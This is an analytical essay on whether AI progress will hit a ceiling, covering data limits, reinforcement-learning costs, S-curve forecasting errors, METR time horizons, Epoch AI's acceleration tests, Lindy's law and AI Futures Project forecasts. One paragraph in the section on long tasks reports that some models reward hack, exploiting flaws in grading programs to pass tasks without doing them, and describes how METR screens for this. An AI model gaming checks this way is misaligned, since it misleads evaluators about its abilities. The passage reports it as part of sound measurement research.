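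A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI thought power supplies would allow by 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens. Developers would therefore run short of text slightly before they ran short of power. Text would run out sooner if they trained smaller networks on more text than the rule suggests, as they often do because smaller networks are cheaper to use.

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models learn almost as much from up to four passes through a text as from the same amount of new text. Three passes through 300 trillion tokens would provide enough data for the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

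The formula also predicts that an infinitely large network trained once on 300 trillion tokens would have a reducible loss of about 0.011, compared with Chinchilla's 0.157. If the formula holds for 600 times more data than the largest runs used to fit it, running out of text would stop the loss from falling only after most of the possible reduction had happened.

Models can also write text for other models to learn from. Coveney and Succi warn that a model that learns from its own output gradually loses the rare cases and becomes worse. This danger is real when nobody filters the output. But when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, developers can discard the mistakes, and the remaining text may be better than most human text on the subject.

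Synthetic data works well when worked proofs are scarce but poorly when facts are, because filtering cannot supply missing facts, such as an unrecorded birthday.

### Reinforcement learning and its price

People who dispute that scaling is over usually point to reasoning models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that these models have only postponed the problem, because reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability.

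He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Letting the model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a similar pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

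Ord then converted this into generations of GPT models. Each generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the last for pre-training, the stage where the model learns to predict text. By earlier estimates, a model needs about 1,000 times as much computation while answering to match the gain from one such step. Reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as longer answers do, so it would need 1,000,000 times as much training compute for the same gain.

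The early increases in reinforcement learning were feasible because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of the pre-training compute to 10%, total compute rises by less than a tenth. But in July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord calculated that a full GPT-sized step beyond Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity production.

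If he is right, most further gains have to come from longer answers, which customers pay for every time they use the model. This changes the economics a lot, since a company pays for training only once. He found that o1's training had let it make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

His conversion is much less certain than the final number makes it look. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, the test covers one kind of mathematics, and the calculation multiplies several rough exchange rates together. The rates also can't be the same for every task. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models added up long lists of numbers. Making the models larger did not stop them from compounding their own mistakes, but training them to reason with reinforcement learning did, so no amount of pre-training in the experiment could replace reinforcement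 learning for fixing that weakness.

The calculation also assumes that the method stays as it was in 2025. Kaplan's law likewise assumed a fixed method, and two years later a better balance of model size and data improved performance for the same amount of compute. Models have improved since Ord wrote, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but developers reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they found a more efficient kind of reinforcement learning or just used more of it.

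### Better algorithms and the latest on pre-training

A scaling law describes one way of training. When researchers find a better one, the constants change and the whole curve moves down. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, the reducible loss would halve in just under four years without any growth in compute. If compute also kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the reducible loss would halve about every 19 months.

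However, Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, and its data ended in 2023. Some of the past gains also came from corrections that developers can make only once, such as fixing the balance between network size and training text. By the corrected formula, a smaller network trained on more text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Ord wrote that the growth of pre-training had stalled, a view GPT-4.5 had made common, but Google's experience a month later suggests otherwise. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Chinchilla and helps lead Google's Gemini project, said in November 2025 that improved pre-training was a large part of the advance from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. He said the jump was as big as any his team had seen and that there were no walls in sight. He was promoting his own company's product and gave no loss figures, so outsiders could not check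 whether Gemini 3 had moved along the old scaling curve or started a new one.

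## Fitting a ceiling to the trend in AI progress

No theory of scaling gives a ceiling for language models, so some researchers have tried to estimate one from data. They plot capability against release date, fit a curve that levels off, and take the level where it flattens as the ceiling. This method rarely works before growth has slowed. Mathematicians can show why by testing it on curves whose ceilings they chose.

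### The logistic curve

The most common kind of S-curve, or sigmoid, is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the level reached so far and y' is how fast it is rising. L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when the ceiling is still far away. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1, so y' ≈ ky and growth is exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

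Suppose bacteria grow in a dish with room for a million of them. At 10,000 bacteria, the percentage growth rate is 99% of k. At 500,000 it is half of k, and at 900,000 it is a tenth of k. The number of new bacteria per hour rises until the population y reaches 500,000, which is half of L, and then falls. This point is called the inflection point.

In a dish ten times as large, the growth rate at 10,000 bacteria would be 99.9% of k. To tell the two dishes apart at that stage, a biologist who already knew k would have to measure the growth rate to within about 1%.

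### Why early data don't show the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why people keep making bad forecasts with S-curves that fit the past very well. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate, k, but very little about the ceiling, L. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate L but not k.

In principle, three exact measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve completely. In practice measurements have errors, and there is usually no guarantee that the process follows a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which even perfect data would not help. They replace the bracket in the equation with

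min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Growth is then exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, and only after that does it begin to slow. They draw this curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. If all four curves start at 0.01 and k is 1, they leave the shared exponential at these points:

| Ceiling L | Level at which growth starts to slow | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.6 |
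| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The four curves are identical before time 3.2, so no one could distinguish a ceiling of 0.5 from a ceiling of 5 using measurements from that period, even with infinitely many perfect ones.

Something similar can happen when the first people affected differ from the rest. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. The same could happen with a new technology if enthusiasts adopt it first, because their behaviour may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

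### Why fitted curves bend near the present

The fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so a fit that places the inflection point today implies a ceiling of about twice today's level. When the data contain almost no information about L, the current level is the only scale available, and the estimate ends up near it.

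Forecasts of "peak oil" are the best-known case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, although fracking lifted it past that level almost half a century later. Forecasters have predicted an imminent worldwide peak for decades, while production kept rising. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since the Earth contains a finite amount of oil. But they could not work out from production figures how much of it people would eventually find worth extracting.

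Similar mistakes showed up much faster with Covid-19. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of about 14 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. Astral Codex Ten adds the example of solar power, where official forecasts repeatedly predicted that installations would level off almost immediately, but installations kept growing at the same rate.

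### When the ceiling is known in advance

S-curves work much better when L is known independently of the trend. Because chemistry limits the exhaust speed of hydrogen rocket engines, engineers know that today's engines could gain at most about 30%. They would know this even if they had built only one engine. A forecaster fitting a curve to the history of these engines would only have to estimate the timing.

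Epidemics are an intermediate case. No more people can catch a disease than exist, and in a simple model the outbreak starts to die down once a fraction

1 − 1/R₀

of the population has had it, where R₀ is the number of people each patient infects at the start. If R₀ is somewhere between 2 and 4, that fraction is between a half and three-quarters. This is a useful range, although Sandberg and colleagues point out that R₀ is itself very uncertain early in a new epidemic.

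Tests of AI also have a known maximum, 100%, but a model can approach it without nearing a limit on capability. When models were close to full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematics still had plenty of harder problems. Researchers looking for a ceiling on capability need a measure without a built-in maximum.

### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely discussed measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

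Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark automatically. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, spent more than 2,500 hours in total attempting most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded.

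Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The function σ is a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's chance of success changes with task length, so using it requires no assumption about whether progress over the years will level off.

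Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date. The points lay close to a straight line, so h grew exponentially. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled about as quickly.

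The level of METR's time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, so whether something is a "two-hour task" depends a lot on who does it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

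### The Wharton paper

METR had considered an S-curve for the trend and concluded that any inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

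The S-curve also seemed to fit far better. Its mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the only unit that makes sense for models with horizons under three hours, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

The comparison depends on how errors are measured. METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues chose theirs to minimise errors in the horizon itself, then scored both curves by those errors. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, and GPT-5 a horizon of 120 minutes instead of 137.

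| Model | METR's horizon | Curve's horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.09 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 120 minutes | 289 | 0.04 |

The curve is off by a factor of ten for GPT-2 but by only 12% for GPT-5. If errors are measured in minutes, the GPT-5 error still counts about 3,000 times as much as the GPT-2 error. Measuring them in doublings instead makes the GPT-2 error count about 300 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

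The first five years of data therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, which depends mostly on the last few models. Their horizons rose by roughly similar amounts each month, which looks like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve, so the best fit has its inflection point among them. A fit in logarithms weights every model about equally, so it depends mostly on the six-year record of steady doubling.

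Fitting the logarithm of the horizon seems better than fitting it in minutes, because METR's errors grow with the horizon. A model measured at two hours might really be at one or four, while the estimate for GPT-2 would not be off by an hour. Fitting in minutes treats a noisy recent measurement as if it were as precise as an old one.

Even if both curves had been fitted in the same way, a lower error for the logistic curve would be weak evidence of a ceiling. A logistic curve has one more parameter than an exponential and can match any exponential arbitrarily closely over past data if its ceiling is high enough, so it will always fit that data at least about as well.

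### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability added by training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. Because the parts multiply, a new technology that improves rapidly while an old one flattens can keep the total growing quickly. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of such staggered S-curves grows rapidly until the last inflection point and then levels off. Airspeed records rose similarly when jets replaced propellers.

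When they fitted this model to METR's data, the inflection point for base ability came out at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its squared error was 203.7, which is better than METR's exponential but much worse than the single S-curve. (They fitted it in a different way again, by matching the results on individual tasks.)

The account is plausible as history, since reasoning models arrived just as many people thought that larger base models were giving poor returns. But the plateau comes from the assumption that there are only two technologies, and the data cannot show whether a third is coming.

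Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They consider both a plateau and exponential growth plausible, and say they did not aim to produce a rigorous forecast. They point out that they judged their curves on the same data used to fit them, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison of errors unfair. They also say that the multiplication needs much more testing. Their more modest claim, that 15 data points could not rule out a plateau, was correct.

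### What the next models did

The single S-curve's prediction failed almost at once. The curve must level off at twice its June 2025 height. The leading time horizon then was between o3's 110 minutes and GPT-5's 137 minutes, so the predicted ceiling was roughly four hours.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about three times the ceiling. Anthropic released the model in the same month as the Wharton paper. The estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, was already about half as long as Opus 4.6's. METR had moved to a new set of tasks in January, but this hardly affects the comparison, since METR (2026) found that the new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old margins of error.

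The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few for it to fail. David Rein of METR warned people to take the noise seriously. Even the lower bound of 5 hours is above the fitted ceiling.

The two-part model lasted longer because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubling every seven months, the exponential reaches about 7 hours by then. In the model, reasoning ability was halfway up its S-curve at that point, so it could at most double the total after that. If the base part had already flattened, the horizon would never pass about 14 hours.

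METR's updated results suggest that AI has passed the ceiling estimated by the two-part model. They appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which used a set of tasks extended to much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, nearly three times the estimated ceiling. These figures are second-hand, but they would have to be badly wrong for the ceiling to hold.

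Both inflection points fell within eight months of the paper's publication, one just before and one just after. Sandberg and colleagues had described this bias five years earlier.

### Long tasks and cheating

The horizon measurements that refuted the Wharton curves also have problems. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks that are easy enough. With few hard tasks left, a model with a 20-hour horizon would look much like one with a 100-hour horizon.

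This makes METR's chart particularly bad at detecting a slowdown near the top. If horizons had stopped growing at 30 hours, the old set of tasks could not have shown it clearly. The longer tasks added in November help, but they are expensive to check because that requires paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

Some models also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks their work, which may earn them a pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a search for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks, after which several people review the suspicious ones and decide on a final score. Missed cheating makes a horizon too long. Marking every cheat as a failure could make it too short, since some of those models might have managed the task without cheating.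 When only a handful of very long tasks determine the result, a few such decisions can change it a lot.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. He is right that an employer would not keep a programmer who failed half the time. But the choice of 50% matters less for finding a ceiling, because Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate grew almost as fast.

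### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided one weakness of the Wharton paper by testing curves on models they had not been fitted to. It used four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

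Combined indexes are necessary because hardly any single test suits both an early model and a recent one. Epoch AI built its mathematics index by assuming that a model answers a question correctly with probability

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI uses the same kind of formula. If two tests share some models, the overlap fixes how hard they are relative to each other, and models that never took the same test can go on the same scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

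Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and used them to predict the models released over the next six months. It added one more model to the fitting data, predicted again, and repeated this to the end of the record. It also checked whether leaving out single models or short stretches of data would change how the curves ranked.

On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

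Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to see. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

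This is good evidence that progress had not slowed by April 2026, but it does not test for a ceiling. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, and the slowest-growing one without a break was a straight line. A line with a break could have detected a sharp slowdown, but not a gradual approach to a limit.

Later ECI figures don't show a slowdown either. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. That yearly gain is about 70% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The higher figure isn't evidence of acceleration, because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

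### The shape depends on the scale

The same progress can look exponential, straight or S-shaped depending on how researchers measure it. If a model's horizon of h hours keeps doubling at a steady rate, and β is 1 in METR's formula, then its chance of completing a four-hour task is h/(h + 4), which follows an S-curve over time.

| Doublings | Horizon (hours) | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
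| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% |
| 6 | 64 | 94% |

The horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the success rate follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at 50%. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress was nearing its end, even though the horizon was still growing at the same exponential rate.

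Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. We can usually tell that one model is better than another, but not whether the improvement was twice as big as the previous one. If so, "exponential" and "levelling off" describe progress on a particular scale, and a ceiling has a clear meaning only if it is a definite task that models never manage.

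Time horizons are easier to interpret than most scores, but equal steps in them don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons up to 30 minutes required little gain in ability, while the later growth required larger gains than METR's chart implies.

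A horizon might also rise sharply without any sudden change in ability. Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could have an infinite horizon, because there might be no task length at which it usually failed and people succeeded. An exponential curve would then be too low.

### What the trend can rule out

Steady growth implies a minimum height for any ceiling, but that minimum depends on the shape of the curve. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the relative growth rate at level y is 1 − y/L times its original value. The confidence interval for METR's doubling time is about 19% either way, so suppose that a slowdown of less than a fifth would go unnoticed. If the time horizon is 40 hours and no slowdown is visible, y/L is at most a fifth, so the ceiling is at least 200 hours.

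On the curve that Sandberg and colleagues used, growth stays exponential until halfway to the ceiling, L, which could be as low as 80 hours. If growth could stop without warning, the ceiling could be at 41 hours. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and adds that small changes in early data would give very different ceilings. The sensitivity to early data is a sound reason, but the absence of slowing is weak evidence against a ceiling that is still some distance away.

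Work that is hard to check might also have a lower ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

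Results from real research jobs are lower than METR's too. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The October horizon is a small fraction of a working week, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend.

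At 80% success, the same formula gives a horizon of only about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, although this extrapolates well beyond the tasks that OpenAI reported. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also looks at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from the ECI and METR's chart are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google, and that the gap has been growing.

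So the same seven months at OpenAI could look like steady exponential growth or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate. The company also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks of the same length, progress was faster than the percentages show.

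## How forecasters weigh a possible ceiling

AI's record so far is consistent with many possible ceilings, so forecasters have to decide how likely each one is. In March 2025, Carlini gave a forecast with what he called very wide error bars. He would not be surprised if, in three to five years, language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if, in five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He thought both extremes were unlikely and expected something in between.

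He named signs to watch for on each path. On the fast path, somebody would show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. On the path to a plateau, developers would release more models like GPT-4.5, further training would improve them little, and funding might dry up. Developers now routinely train models on solutions that earlier models produced, so the sign of the fast path has appeared, while the signs of a plateau mostly have not. His three-to-five-year period ends between 2028 and 2030, so both futures are still possible.

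Using wide error bars is good advice, but a forecast also needs a probability for the plateau. One person could put it at 10% and another at 60%, and both could say their error bars were wide.

### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust anybody's model of AI progress. The law is a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last, at the median, as long again as it already has.

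The rule follows from one assumption, which is that we have come across the process at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age and s some further stretch of time. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process will outlast s only if that fraction is below a/(a + s), so

P(ends within s) = s/(a + s)

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the formula with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, so the formula puts its chance of erupting in the next hour at about 1 in 880 million. The other erupted ten minutes ago, so its chance of erupting in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%.

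For AI he counts from 2019, when most people date the start of the scaling era, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is

2/(7 + 2) = 2/9 ≈ 22%

and the median is another seven years. The physicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He gave it even odds of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

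Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. This is true of the median, but the mean is infinite because the chance of lasting another s years falls so slowly as s grows. A seven-year-old trend, for example, would have a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years. Nobody believes this about AI, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what such a distribution would mean in that case.

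The choice of start date is a bigger problem in practice.

| What started | Year | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason | 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| The scaling era | 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 11% |

All four dates are defensible. Alexander's wording arguably favours the first, because he counts the time since the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The trend would then be two years old, with even odds of changing again within the next two years. But that change could be another acceleration, so the odds of a plateau in that time would be lower than even.

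The assumption that we are observing the AI trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Gott saw the Berlin Wall because he happened to be in Berlin as a tourist, whereas people ask how long the AI trend will last because it has already gone on long enough to alarm them.

Lindy's law also estimates when a trend will end rather than how high it will get, which is what a ceiling limits. Suppose the leading time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months. After two years it would have doubled six times and reached 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If the trend then stopped, it would have ended early by Lindy's law but still gone far enough to change most office jobs. So the 22% is not the chance that AI falls short of human level.

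### Trying the rule on the airspeed record

The official airspeed record began in 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 41 kilometres per hour, and stopped rising with the SR-71 in 1976. In 1913 the trend was seven years old, the age of the scaling era now. Lindy's law would then have put the median end in 1920, with only a 10% chance (7/70) that the trend would last the further 63 years it did. In 1941 its median estimate would have been 1976, exactly right. In 1974, two years before the trend ended, it would have put the chance of an end within two years at 3%.

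This pattern applies to any trend that eventually stops, not just to aircraft. The median predicted end date is too early during the first half of the trend's life and too late during the second half. A forecast based only on the trend's age should behave this way, so no single trend can refute the rule. Forecasters also can't use the rule to tell when the end is near, because each year of progress makes the next year look safer.

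Alexander therefore treats Lindy's law as a last resort. He would rather forecasters understood the process, as epidemiologists try to do with an outbreak. He wants anyone who claims that AI will stop short of some level to offer either a model of the process or a reason for departing from that default.

### What a model of the process assumes

The most detailed public forecasting models come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder.

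Their simplest version needs three numbers. The uplift u is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and they assume that u − 1 doubles every d months. If the Automated Coder needs an uplift of U, it arrives after

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. That points to spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the answer would be late 2027.

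This formula has no ceiling. The fuller model contains an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but its creators set the curve to level off above 100%. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding task better than AI, which the creators consider unrealistic. They may well be right, but they decided this before running the model, so the model's dates are not evidence that AI will get past every obstacle to automating code.

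Forecasters account for possible ceilings after running the model, when they adjust its result by hand. Eli Lifland moves his dates later because data may run short and the model may contain unnoticed mistakes. He has some reason to do so, since he chose 2030 for a similar milestone when an earlier model gave December 2028, and he now thinks his own date looks better. Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. His remaining 20% has to cover a lasting limit of the method and everything else that could prevent the milestone from being reached by January 2035.

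Within three months, the model proved wrong in the other direction, underestimating how much AI had sped up progress. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's AI progress was running at very roughly twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance.

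They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Refitting the full model to METR's estimate gives February 2027, but also accounting for a slower pace in May moves the date later.

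A result that a model gave a 4% chance could mean that the model was wrong, that something unlikely happened or that the measurement is off. Lifland and colleagues think the main problem is the model. The measurement may also be off, since its range is wide and, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

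In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these forecasts, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from the gap between benchmark trends and real work at OpenAI and Google.

### If AI needs a new paradigm

Alexander thinks that AGI needn't be far off even if it requires something other than language models, which is the reason many sceptics give for expecting a long wait. In Astral Codex Ten he applies Lindy's law to the wait for a new paradigm, an advance as big as the transformer of 2017. Nine years have passed without one, so by that law the median remaining wait is another nine years.

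The chance of an arrival within s years is 25% when s/(a + s) = 1/4, so s = a/3. That is three years for another advance as big as the transformer, and a little over five for one as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010. A sceptic who follows the rule should therefore give a 25% chance to a suitable paradigm arriving within three to five years. Many people who expect language models to suffice without a new paradigm have similar dates in mind.

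The same distribution also allows much longer, less alarming waits. The chance of an advance reaches 75% only at s = 3a, so there is a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander's history of the field includes such a wait. He lists the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and nothing comparable until 2010. Somebody who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next big advance by 1985, but would have waited 34 years.

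The airspeed record shows both outcomes. By 1939, propeller aircraft had held it for 33 years, which would have given a median wait of another 33 years for a replacement, but a jet took the record six years later. By 1976, jets had held it for 31 years, and nothing has replaced them in that category in the 50 years since.

Alexander expects the wait for AI to be shorter than the rule implies, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI itself may soon help them. He also argues that AI companies won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling fails, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals. But if most of the new researchers are improving language models, the field's growth has done less to find a replacement for them than the number of researchers suggests, and the companies would start searching for one late.

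He also thinks that progress would resume from wherever language models had stopped. He says that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that the chips are now in place. Jets did start where propellers left off, reaching 975 kilometres per hour in 1945 after a propeller record of 755. But rockets started far below the height balloons had reached. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in 1926, when people in balloons had already been above 10 kilometres, and it took until 1942 for a German V-2 to pass 80 kilometres. Large data centres make such a low start less likely for AI, provided that the new method runs well on the same chips.

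The sceptics' case is stronger when they name what is missing. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, gives the example of learning from video, which AI models do much less well than learning from text. Researchers have worked on the problem for years, and the post's author says they aren't held back by a lack of data or compute.

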